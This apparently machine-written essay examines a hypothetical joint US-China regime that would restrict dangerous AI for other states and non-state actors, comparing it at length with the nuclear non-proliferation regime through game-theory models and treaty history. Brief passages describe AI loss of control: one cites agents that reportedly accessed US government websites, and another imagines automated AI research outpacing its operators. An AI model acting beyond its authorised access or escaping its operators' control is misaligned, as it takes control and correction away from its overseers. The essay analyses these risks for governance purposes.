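# Great-power AI oversight aimed at other states and non-state actors

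## What a joint regime of the leading AI powers would be

A great-power condominium over artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible arrangement in which the strongest AI powers, in practice the United States and China, decide together who else may have dangerous AI, while exempting their own programs from the limits and inspections they impose. These two sponsors would found, fund and enforce the arrangement, most likely through an international agency. They would restrain outsiders to prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. The outsiders would be other states and non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a government's authority, from criminal gangs to a lone attacker.

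No joint regime of the leading AI powers exists, but the idea is less remote than it was. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Zheng Lefeng, who takes part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, has put the core bargain most plainly. Replying to Kyle Chan's essay in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Zheng argued that the two countries should leave each other's AI development alone and work together to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. A condominium would go further and hold back other states too. Zheng also warned against denying technology wholesale and wanted the two powers to start something that would grow into a broad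 framework under the United Nations, whereas the founders of a condominium would stay in charge.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Inspectors can also count chips, which makes compute the obvious thing to police. A frontier program is a project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Chan places the vast majority of top models in American or Chinese labs and the most powerful computing clusters in the same two countries, which is why the regime would have few sponsors. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded by anyone, so its maker can no longer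 control its use. One example is Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, which briefly led the open-weight rankings in April 2026, according to Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download*.

### From shared territory to shared control

In international law, a condominium is a territory over which two or more states share sovereignty without dividing it into national zones. Britain and France ran the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, this way from 1906 to 1980. Such territories are rare because the states have to keep cooperating, and the arrangement rarely lasts once their agreement breaks down. A condominium over AI would have the same weakness, because no higher authority could hold its two sponsors to it.

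Students of international relations use "condominium" more loosely, for joint rule by great powers over matters that also concern others. Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, asked what part the great powers play in keeping order among states. As quoted by E-IR, a website on international relations, he wrote that they "manage their relations with one another" and "exploit their preponderance" over everyone else, sometimes alone and sometimes in concert. Condominium is a joint use of that preponderance. Bull referred readers to Carsten Holbraad's essay "Condominium and Concert" for a full analysis of the term.

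Bull also thought that great powers hold their status partly by right, not by strength alone. Washington and Beijing have the strength, since they have the models and the chips, but it's much less clear that anyone has granted them the right. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed, which a condominium would make a formal rule.

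Writers have applied the word "condominium" to the United States and China before, in contexts other than AI. The National Interest's *Two Cheers for Yalta* describes a "shadow condominium" in which the two countries steady the Korean Peninsula and avoid a direct clash over Taiwan, without formally sharing power or dividing Asia into spheres of influence. A condominium over AI would cover only one technology, but it would need much more machinery: rules, inspectors, and an agreed way to punish outsiders who break the rules.

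### Three designs

Proposals for international control of AI differ most in whom they bind. Three designs are easy to confuse because each can involve an agency and restrictions on chips.

The outsiders-only design is a condominium in the strict sense. The sponsors track chips, guard the parameters of their best models and press other countries to do the same, but no inspector enters a sponsor's own laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something close to this, with fewer targets. They want the great powers to keep AI chips and weaponizable AI systems from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which leaves out most countries. They also expect the great powers to be restrained by a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance must assume that its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or,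 in the worst case, by striking the data centres. This restraint comes from rivals' threats, without any agency being involved.

Even in this design, the sponsors could not exempt themselves completely, because any outsider with an internet connection and enough chips can download and run a freely published model. To stop proliferation, China and the United States would each have to prevent its own companies from publishing any model it judged too dangerous. Both countries could still build and use such models.

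The civilian-only design binds civilian work everywhere, including inside the sponsors, and exempts state and military programs. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or projects, against international standards. To enforce the standards, states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, from the research institute GovAI, likens the organization to the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. Most frontier programs belong to companies, so on paper this design covers much more of the AI work inside the sponsors than the outsiders-only design does.

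How far a joint regime would reach depends on where the line falls between civilian and military AI. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems that suppliers market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exclusions recur across the countries it covers. Governments often publish no rules for the excluded systems, so an observer cannot tell whether the rules are secret or don't exist. General-purpose models make this worse, because a company could train a model for office work and license it to a defence ministry, which could then adapt it without any inspector seeing.

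The sponsor-binding design puts the leading powers under the same limits as everyone else. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work on demand, and eventually to use it for a worldwide Halt on frontier development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Zheng's bargain, by contrast, works because neither side has to restrain itself.

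A regime that denies chips to outsiders may also bind its own members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which states that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips, while states that joined would have to track their own chips and accept an international agency's safeguards. In an outsiders-only regime, the sponsors would deny chips to others without following such rules themselves.

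Nuclear history offers a precedent for each extreme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. One of their cases is the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, was relatively successful. Hatz also reports the standing criticism that relying on a "club" of advanced states risks deepening the divide between haves and have-nots.

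### Who could cause a catastrophe

Writers on AI risk usually sort catastrophes by mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues name three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI. Barnett and Scher list four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of something like a permanent authoritarian regime. For judging a condominium, it is more useful to sort catastrophes by who causes the harm, which gives five sources, because the regime is meant to restrain some actors and not others.

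1. Non-state misuse. A terrorist group, gang or individual uses AI to make a biological weapon or to cripple infrastructure, or deliberately sets a dangerous AI agent loose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a similar group could do with expert-level help.
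2. Third-state programs. A government other than the sponsors builds, buys or steals dangerous AI and then misuses it or fails to control it.
3. Misuse by a sponsor. One of the leading powers turns its AI on its own population or on other countries. AI-driven surveillance that makes a dictatorship impossible to remove is the standard example.
4. Loss of control inside a sponsor's program. An AI system there pursues ends that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of copies of a system design their successors faster than people can follow. If anyone runs this at full throttle, they think, losing control is the default outcome.
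5. Conflict between sponsors. The two powers go to war because one seems about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, or because sabotage of a data centre escalates.

Some cases fit more than one category on the list. If a gang uses a model stolen from an American company, the weakness was in a sponsor's program but the harm is non-state misuse. Loss of control can happen anywhere, and it counts under whoever ran the system. A small incident of this general kind has already occurred inside one of the sponsors. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Görgen 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). No catastrophe followed, but a regime that monitored only outsiders would not have covered the incident.

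That regime targets non-state misuse and third-state programs and, at best, affects the other three sources of risk indirectly. The civilian-only design also covers loss of control in commercial labs. Only the sponsor-binding design covers loss of control in state programs too, and it might ease the rivalry that leads to war. It does less to prevent a sponsor from abusing the AI it already has.

Barnett and Scher's ratings suggest that success against one source of risk implies little about the others. They rate four risks in each of four futures, none of which is a condominium: a Halt, an American national project that races for dominance, the present light regulation, and a standoff under threat of sabotage. They rate misuse as low in three of the four futures, but loss of control as low only under the Halt, and they rate the risk of war as high under both the national project and the standoff.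 These are the judgements of two people who favour a Halt, but a reader can disagree with the ratings and still accept that keeping AI from terrorists and keeping control of it are separate achievements.

### What it would mean to end the acute risk

Acute risk is the present chance of catastrophe from advanced AI, on the view that this chance is too high to bear for long. It ends when the yearly chance becomes low and stays low. Both conditions matter, as some arithmetic makes clear. If $h_t$ is the chance of catastrophe in year $t$, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of getting through $n$ years is

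$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of a catastrophe, but suppose it is 2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe over fifty years is then about 64%. A policy that permanently halves the yearly chance lowers this to about 40%, which is a large gain but still a terrible prospect. A policy that removes the danger completely for ten years, after which it returns in full, lowers it to about 55%. A policy that permanently cuts the yearly chance to 0.01% lowers it to about half a percent. The first policy reduces the acute risk, the second postpones it, and only the third ends it.

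When the yearly chances are small, the total yearly risk is roughly the sum of the risks from the five sources. If outsiders accounted for half of the 2%, a regime that stopped every one of them and changed nothing else would leave a risk of 1% a year, or about 40% over fifty years. Whether a condominium could end the acute risk therefore depends largely on how much of the danger comes from the sponsors, and on whether the regime reduces or increases that part.

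The acceptable level of risk is a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They want tolerance for AI risk to stay near that level, and worry that a race could push officials to accept a risk of ten percent or more. But Compton's figure was for a single test, and a yearly limit that has to hold for decades is harder to keep.

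The phrase "acute risk period" comes from people who work on extinction risk from AI. An early use is in a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2017) argued that to choose a good long-run future, humanity first needs a stable period in which to improve its knowledge and judgement. It cannot have one while artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades, because people would then make irreversible decisions in a hurry. MIRI concluded that an "end to the acute risk period" has to come before the stable period.

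MIRI thought this would most likely come from one careful, well-secured project, not a treaty. The project would build a limited AGI and use it to develop a technology that would remove the danger. By 2025 MIRI's researchers favored international agreement instead. Barnett and Scher use a similar phrase, "acute risk mitigation", for something much smaller, the first stage of a Halt, followed by a short-term pause and a long-term moratorium.

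Many proposals for AI would postpone the danger, and some of their proponents say so. Hendrycks and colleagues think their standoff may delay superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they do not intend it to last for decades. The Halt is harder to classify. Barnett and Scher want it to continue until the field is justifiably confident that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of research, and they concede that it is not a complete strategy. The yearly risk would be low while the Halt held, but if it collapsed after ten years with the research unfinished, it would have postponed the danger.

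## Why rival powers would cooperate against outsiders

No higher authority could hold the sponsors of a condominium to it, so it would last only while each gained more from enforcing it than from leaving the work to the other or exempting its own friends. The nuclear case suggests that this is possible, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together from the 1960s to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons while each was still preparing for war with the other. Political scientists have built formal models to explain this cooperation, and historians have disputed the results.

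### The sponsors' incentives as a game

Suppose an outsider is about to acquire a dangerous capability that threatens both sponsors. Each sponsor gains $b$ if the outsider fails, no matter who stops it. Stopping the outsider uses up $c$ in money, lost trade and influence. A sponsor that acts alone bears all of $c$, while two that act together split it equally. If neither acts, neither gains anything. If $b$ is 10, the outcome depends on $c$.

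| Cost of stopping the outsider | Both act | One acts alone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 each | 4 for the one that acts, 10 for the other | One acts, perhaps after a delay |
| 16 | 2 each | −6 for the one that acts, 10 for the other | Nobody acts without an agreement |
| 24 | −2 each | −14 for the one that acts, 10 for the other | Nobody acts |

When the cost is 6, a sponsor that expects its rival to do nothing will act alone, because it gains 4 instead of 0. But it would gain 10 if its rival acted alone, so both may wait while the outsider makes progress. When the cost is 16, neither will act alone, and neither will join if the other starts, because joining brings 2 and standing aside brings 10. Yet both would do better acting together than doing nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement helps most in this case. In general, a sponsor is willing to act alone if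 $c$ is below $b$, and joint action benefits both if $c$ is below $2b$.

Cooperation is harder when the outsider is an ally of one of the rival powers. An ally with a dangerous capability is a risk to its patron, because it may stop taking advice or start a war, but it also adds to the patron's strength against the rival. Suppose each patron has one ally that wants the capability, and only the patron has enough influence to stop it. By restraining its ally, the patron loses 6 and gains only 4, while the rival gains 10. A patron considering only its own ally would therefore excuse it, since restraint would leave the patron 2 worse off. If both patrons restrain their allies, each ends up with 4 − 6 + 10 = 8. If both excuse them, each gets 0, and if only one restrains its ally, it gets −2 and its rival gets 10. Each patron restrains its ally in exchange for the other doing the same, so neither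 would accept a deal that covered only its own ally.

The threat of ending such a deal holds it together. A sponsor that keeps the deal gets 8 every year. One that secretly excuses its ally gets 10 a year until the rival finds out, and nothing after that. Let $\delta$ be the weight a sponsor gives to next year's gains relative to this year's, and $n$ the number of years before the rival discovers the cheating. Keeping the deal is the better choice when $\delta^n \ge 0.2$. If discovery takes one year, a weight of 0.2 is enough, and almost any government would meet that. If it takes five years, the weight has to be at least 0.72, and if it takes ten, 0.85. This is one reason for the sponsors to want an inspection agency, since each could also learn from its reports on outsiders whether the other was going easy on its friends.

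### Why both superpowers had to enforce the nuclear rules

Both motives in the game, sharing the burden and not letting the rival take advantage, appear in the leading theory of how the nuclear nonproliferation regime began. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) set out to combine two older views of the regime. In the "grand bargain" view, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. In the "cartel" view, the superpowers imposed a discriminatory arrangement on everyone else.

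Coe and Vaynman think each view is incomplete. Most states preferred a world in which few countries had the bomb to one in which many did, and so complied by choice. A few wanted the bomb whatever the consequences. If those few had succeeded, others would have had less reason to hold back, since a state is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects its rivals to go without one too. Somebody therefore had to coerce them. Neither superpower would do this alone, because it would have borne the whole burden while its rival took advantage.

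Coercing outsiders is worthwhile for the superpowers only if there are few to coerce. Suppose each superpower gains 100 from a world in which the bomb does not spread and loses 8 for every state they coerce. Coercion is then worthwhile for up to twelve states. If 5 outsiders in 100 are determined to arm, each superpower loses 40 and still benefits overall. If 40 are, each would lose 320, so the superpowers give up. The regime therefore needs most states to comply willingly, so that few have to be coerced, and it needs to coerce the rest, so that the majority stays willing.

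The theory also has to explain why the superpowers did not push for a treaty in the 1950s, when they could have. According to Coe and Vaynman, each saw large advantages in letting selected clients have the weapons until well into the 1960s. The superpowers then learned from France's quarrels with its NATO partners and China's with Moscow that a nuclear-armed ally is hard to manage. In the game above, this lesson raises a patron's payoff from restraining its own ally. If that payoff is −10 because an armed ally is so useful, mutual restraint leaves each side with −6 and no deal is possible. If the payoff rises to 4, the deal is worth 8 to each.

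Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at the expense of particular states. According to reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), the evidence includes joint reactions to suspicious nuclear activity, pressure on other states to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and a shared refusal to help states that were seeking nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and the reactions fitted their predictions. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime reduced proliferation substantially. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about behaviour, because the data concern how the superpowers treated these states, while the claim that fewer states built bombs as a result comes from the theory.

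This account does not require the superpowers to limit each other's arsenals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that rivals seldom do so.

*A subtle call to greatness*, an article on American policy after the Cold War, disputes the idea that enforcement works best with two powers. While there were two blocs, states that refused to join the nuclear non-proliferation regime could evade pressure from the superpowers. After the Soviet collapse, the United States had more reason and more freedom to press them, and in 1995 it secured the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty although many states considered the regime unjust. This is a good argument that having two enforcers is not an advantage in itself, but it doesn't help the sponsors of an AI regime much. There are two leading AI powers, and an outsider under pressure from one could turn to the other.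 The Cold War is therefore the closer comparison, and neither superpower could enforce the regime then without the other's consent.

### Treaties, side deals and punishment

Coe and Vaynman divide outsiders into those who comply willingly and those whom the superpowers must coerce. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) had already identified a group in between, the states that will comply if offered enough in return, and worked out how much to offer them.

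In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers act as a single player and offer terms to pairs of neighbours in a local arms race. For each neighbour, $z$ measures how intense the rivalry is, and so how much the state would lose by giving up the bomb, while $k$ is the cost of building one. Each neighbour scores 0 if both disarm and $-k$ if both arm. If only one arms, it scores $z-k$ and its unarmed neighbour scores $-z$. The nuclear powers offer a reward $a$ for joining, and threaten a sanction $d$ against any state that refuses to join and a sanction $s$ against any that joins and cheats. Cheating goes undetected with probability $q$.

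A state joins if the reward, plus the sanction it avoids, makes up for what it gives up. It then complies if cheating doesn't pay on average. For a given $d$, the terms that just achieve both are

$$a = z-k-d, \qquad s = \frac{q}{1-q}\,(z-k)+d.$$

A state with $z=8$ and $k=3$ that faces a sanction of 2 for staying out needs a reward of 3 to join. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the penalty for cheating has to be 7, and if they miss four cases in five, it has to be 22. A harsher sanction for staying out reduces the reward needed, but it also brings in reluctant members who are more tempted to cheat, so the penalty for cheating must rise too.

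The nuclear powers can offer these terms in one treaty or in separate deals. A single treaty is easier to negotiate, but it has to give every member as much as the most reluctant one demands. Separate deals give each state only what it needs, but each one has to be negotiated. Verdier shows that the best plan combines the two when negotiating is moderately difficult. States that give up little by complying get the treaty alone, as Mexico and Senegal did. States that give up somewhat more also get a side deal. South Korea, for example, dropped its plan to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium after Washington threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor and promised to keep its forces in the country. States that would give up the most, such as India and Pakistan, would demand too much in return, so the nuclear powers leave them out and punish them.

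To test the idea, Verdier estimated how quickly states ratified the treaty, using data on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. A state in a lasting rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41% lower than a similar state without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71%, while a large increase in American aid raised it by only 4%. Comparable increases in wealth and population, which make a bomb easier to afford, lowered the rate by 35% and 23% respectively. The total number of members had no noticeable effect, which counts against the idea that states join because everyone else has.

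Enforcement also mattered. In the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear fuel and equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control what they sold. The group soon split. France, West Germany and others were willing to sell fuel plants that the United States wanted to withhold, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. From 1977 to 1991, states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after.

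The results have weaknesses. The effects of rivalry and guarantees appeared only after Verdier allowed for members of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas, who were slow to join despite their American guarantee. Verdier admits to having no ready explanation for their delay. The test also measures who signed rather than who complied, and Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all signed and then cheated. Most important for a condominium, Verdier treats the nuclear powers as one player and so assumes the cooperation that Coe and Vaynman try to explain.

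Vaynman adds in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) that research by the historian Dane Swango indicates the treaty's promise of civilian nuclear help was hardly an inducement, because Washington was already giving such help and the treaty did not reserve it for members. The promise also appealed mostly to states without much nuclear technology, which were not the ones that worried Washington. This weakens the part of Verdier's account that treats nuclear energy as a bribe. The criticism applies less to the side deals, since a defence guarantee was a real benefit that only a superpower could offer.

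### What the historians dispute

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux's forum, attributes superpower cooperation mainly to strategic parity and doubts that trouble with nuclear-armed allies brought the two sides together. Before Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Washington could share nuclear weapons with its European allies at little risk to itself. Afterwards, any war an ally started might destroy the United States, so preventing war became more important than strengthening the alliance. Moscow's main worry was always West Germany, much more than China. Nuti sees nonproliferation as resulting partly from the wider effort to stabilise Europe.

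The order of events gives Nuti some support. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of Cold War negotiations, counts Eisenhower's 1955 plan for mutual overflights as an immediate failure and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 as a success that later collapsed. The lasting success it identifies is the agreement on nuclear sharing inside NATO, which led to the treaty. So the superpowers had to settle who would control weapons in Europe before they could agree on global rules. Another reviewer in Maddux's forum, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how earlier cooperation fits the theory, since the two countries had helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency by 1957 and concluded a partial test ban in 1963.

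Vaynman had in effect answered this kind of objection two years earlier. Reviewing other historians' work in *Forum, No. 8*, Vaynman praised the evidence of collusion but complained that they had no theory of why the regime arose when it did or why the superpowers enforced it as they did. That criticism of the histories is fair, but it does not support any particular theory. In any case, parity fits easily into the game. Under parity, an outsider's war threatens both sponsors directly, which raises $b$ and makes joint action worthwhile in more cases. The main disagreement is about which allies mattered and when.

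Nuti's other, stronger objection is that both superpowers enforced the rules strictly against some states but not others, and changed their minds about the same state. Before the treaty opened for signature, India's criticism of it annoyed Moscow, which feared that West Germany would follow. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, partly because West Germany had by then ratified the treaty and partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington relaxed its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Nuti concludes that the superpowers gave nonproliferation priority only in quiet times.

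The models account poorly for favouritism. Verdier assumes that the superpowers valued nonproliferation equally throughout, and blames the slow years after 1977 on the split among suppliers. But Verdier also records that the United States softened its line on India and Pakistan in those years, and comparing periods cannot separate the two causes. Favouritism may not be the full explanation either. Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcers try to assess whether punishment would change a violator's behaviour and how much harm would follow from letting the violation continue, and that they judge both partly by which other nonproliferation agreements the violator has joined.

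### Which assumptions carry over to AI

The case for a condominium is strongest against terrorists and criminals. Neither sponsor counts them as allies or gains power by letting them have biological weapons, so the simple version of the game applies and the sponsors disagree only over who pays. Most other governments would also be willing to help. But a terrorist group can't join a treaty or accept a defence guarantee, so exclusion is the only one of Verdier's instruments left. The sponsors would have to work through whichever state has the group on its territory.

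Third states raise the problem of allies again, in a milder but more persistent form. In the 1950s each superpower gained by arming selected clients, and today a sponsor can win friends by supplying chips and models. Advanced AI also makes an ally useful in a way that a bomb does not, since the ally can use the same systems in its economy. Even with nuclear weapons, some people still want to make exceptions for allies. Dalton (2026) criticises American advocates of this "friendly proliferation" for rarely engaging with the consequences of a more nuclearised world. But the United States still offers the kind of defence guarantees that were so important in Verdier's results, and a government that relies on one has good reason to listen to Washington.

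The nuclear regime also relied on having few suppliers. The United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, and Verdier's figures suggest how much the regime lost when others began to compete. The sponsors' present lead in models and computing clusters could give them a comparable advantage, but they would lose it much faster. West Germany's sale of nuclear plants to Brazil supplied one country, whereas a company that publishes a dangerous open-weight model supplies everyone at once. In the game, a sponsor that allows this has excused every outsider, and its rival has little reason left to keep the deal.

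Cheating would also be harder to detect. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from Western inspectors for nearly a decade, though the programme employed seven thousand people. Training a frontier model takes a large computing cluster, which inspectors might find more easily, but running a downloaded model or adapting it to a dangerous purpose takes far less computing power. In Verdier's formula, the state that needed a penalty of 7 when inspectors missed half of all cheating would need a penalty of 97 if they missed 95% of it. Slow detection also weakens the bargain between the sponsors, as the $\delta^n$ condition implies.

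Much depends on how many outsiders would comply willingly, because the great powers have the resources to coerce only a few. Most countries want capable AI, whereas most never wanted a nuclear bomb. A typical government would lose almost nothing from a ban on models that help design pathogens, but a great deal from a ban on all frontier models. A narrower ban would therefore make the AI case more like the nuclear one. AI is also getting cheaper, which has the same effect in the model as greater wealth. It lowers $k$, which raises the reward each state would demand.

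It is an open question whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union once did. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asked in 2017 whether rising powers such as China would share the Soviet wish to collude with the United States on nuclear weapons. The recent record is discouraging. Petrovics (2026) describes Russia and China as spoilers of the nuclear sanctions they once supported. AI may be different if China's leaders think a terrorist with a dangerous model is as much a threat to China as to the United States.

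Even sponsors with the right incentives may act late. Nicholas Miller, in *Forum, No. 8*, notes that the superpowers did little in the 1950s, when their lead in nuclear technology was greatest. They finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the shock of China's first test in 1964, and Washington pushed for the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's test in 1974. The superpowers learned of the danger from those tests without being harmed. With AI, the first clear sign that an outsider has a dangerous capability could be an attack.

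## How the nuclear regime worked with its sponsors exempt

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the closest working example of a condominium, and its sponsors have been exempt from most of its rules for more than half a century. Governments built it in four stages: the International Atomic Energy Agency (1957), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the Nuclear Suppliers Group (formed after India's 1974 test) and Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004). Few states have acquired the bomb since the treaty, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing for almost twenty years after the superpowers signed it.

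### The agency, the treaty, the suppliers and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that governments do not use it to make weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, resemble a financial audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, take measurements, install seals and cameras, and compare the declaration with what they find. They aim to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

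An audit of declared material cannot find an undeclared plant. Until 1991, inspectors visited only declared sites and never used their power to demand special inspections of suspect ones. After Iraq's hidden programme was discovered, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice, but only in countries that accept it.

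If the inspectors find cheating, the agency's 35-member board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every country. France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the early 1990s. After they joined, the treaty's five lawful nuclear powers were also the five countries with a veto in the Council, as a critical history of the treaty in New Left Review points out.

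The treaty covers almost every state. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea has left. It has no enforcement clause, and any member can withdraw on three months' notice. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American records, includes a warning that a US State Department analyst wrote shortly before governments signed the treaty. The analyst said a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then leave and quickly build weapons. North Korea took roughly this route, withdrawing in 2003 and testing a nuclear device in 2006.

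The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They agreed on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, and since 1992 they have normally required a buyer without recognised nuclear status to accept inspections on all its nuclear work. The group now has 48 members. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a member that ignores them risks little more than complaints from the others.

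None of these arrangements dealt with private traders. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad through a black-market network whose customers included Libya, Iran and North Korea. In April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such activity a crime, and to guard and control the export of relevant materials. A committee reads the reports that governments file, but it cannot inspect or punish them. Some governments objected that fifteen Council members were making law for everyone else. The resolution also binds the regime's sponsors, but it leaves rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unchanged, so their exemption remained.

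| Part | Binds | Inspector | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | States that sign inspection agreements; the five nuclear powers do so by choice | IAEA | The agency's board, then the Security Council |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly all states, with different duties for the five nuclear powers | IAEA, in states without nuclear weapons | No clause; in practice the Security Council, or strong states acting alone |
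| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Its 48 members, by political commitment | IAEA, in the buyer's country | Each member, through its export licences |
| Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | None | Each government at home; the Security Council in principle |

A condominium over AI would need something like all four parts. Of these, Resolution 1540 is the closest to the bargain Zheng proposed, but it has the weakest checks because it relies on each government to report its own failures to police its companies.

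### Where the exemption sits

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would require giving up its weapons.

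Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. It lets them build as many as they like and help one another, as the United States has helped Britain. Article II forbids the other members to accept or make nuclear weapons. Article III provides for inspections to check compliance with Article II, but not with Article I. It also forbids all members, including the nuclear powers, to export nuclear materials to non-nuclear-weapon states without inspections there, so the sponsors did accept limits on what they could sell.

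The nuclear powers open some civilian plants to inspection by choice. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets while American competitors went uninspected. In response, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to admit inspectors to American plants with no direct national-security role. All five nuclear powers now have "voluntary offer" agreements. Each government chooses which plants to list, and the agency visits only a few of them because it has little reason to spend its budget checking whether a nuclear power is making weapons.

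American officials also made sure the treaty left room for their alliances. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany under American custody, for German forces to use if war broke out. Records in the National Security Archive collection show that when West Germany asked whether the treaty would end this practice, American officials replied that it permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and that they avoided emphasizing this to Moscow. The practice continues, with about 100 American bombs at bases in Europe, and Russia has been preparing to station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

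Article VI was the promise meant to balance all this. In it, members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 had no such article, and they added one after pressure from countries without nuclear weapons. The article sets no deadline or limit on stockpiles. IDSA's *NPT@50*, from an Indian defence institute, objects that it places the same duty on all members, so that in law Mexico is as responsible for nuclear disarmament as the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan thought the wording so loose that it was "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding and changed little.

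The five can also keep these terms as they are, because Article VIII requires all of their votes for any amendment. The other members can no longer let the treaty lapse. They had at first insisted on a 25-year term, after which they would decide whether to renew it, but in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

### Spread and stockpiles

In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency feared that the world would have 10 nuclear states, and then possibly 20. Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty often use higher numbers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states.

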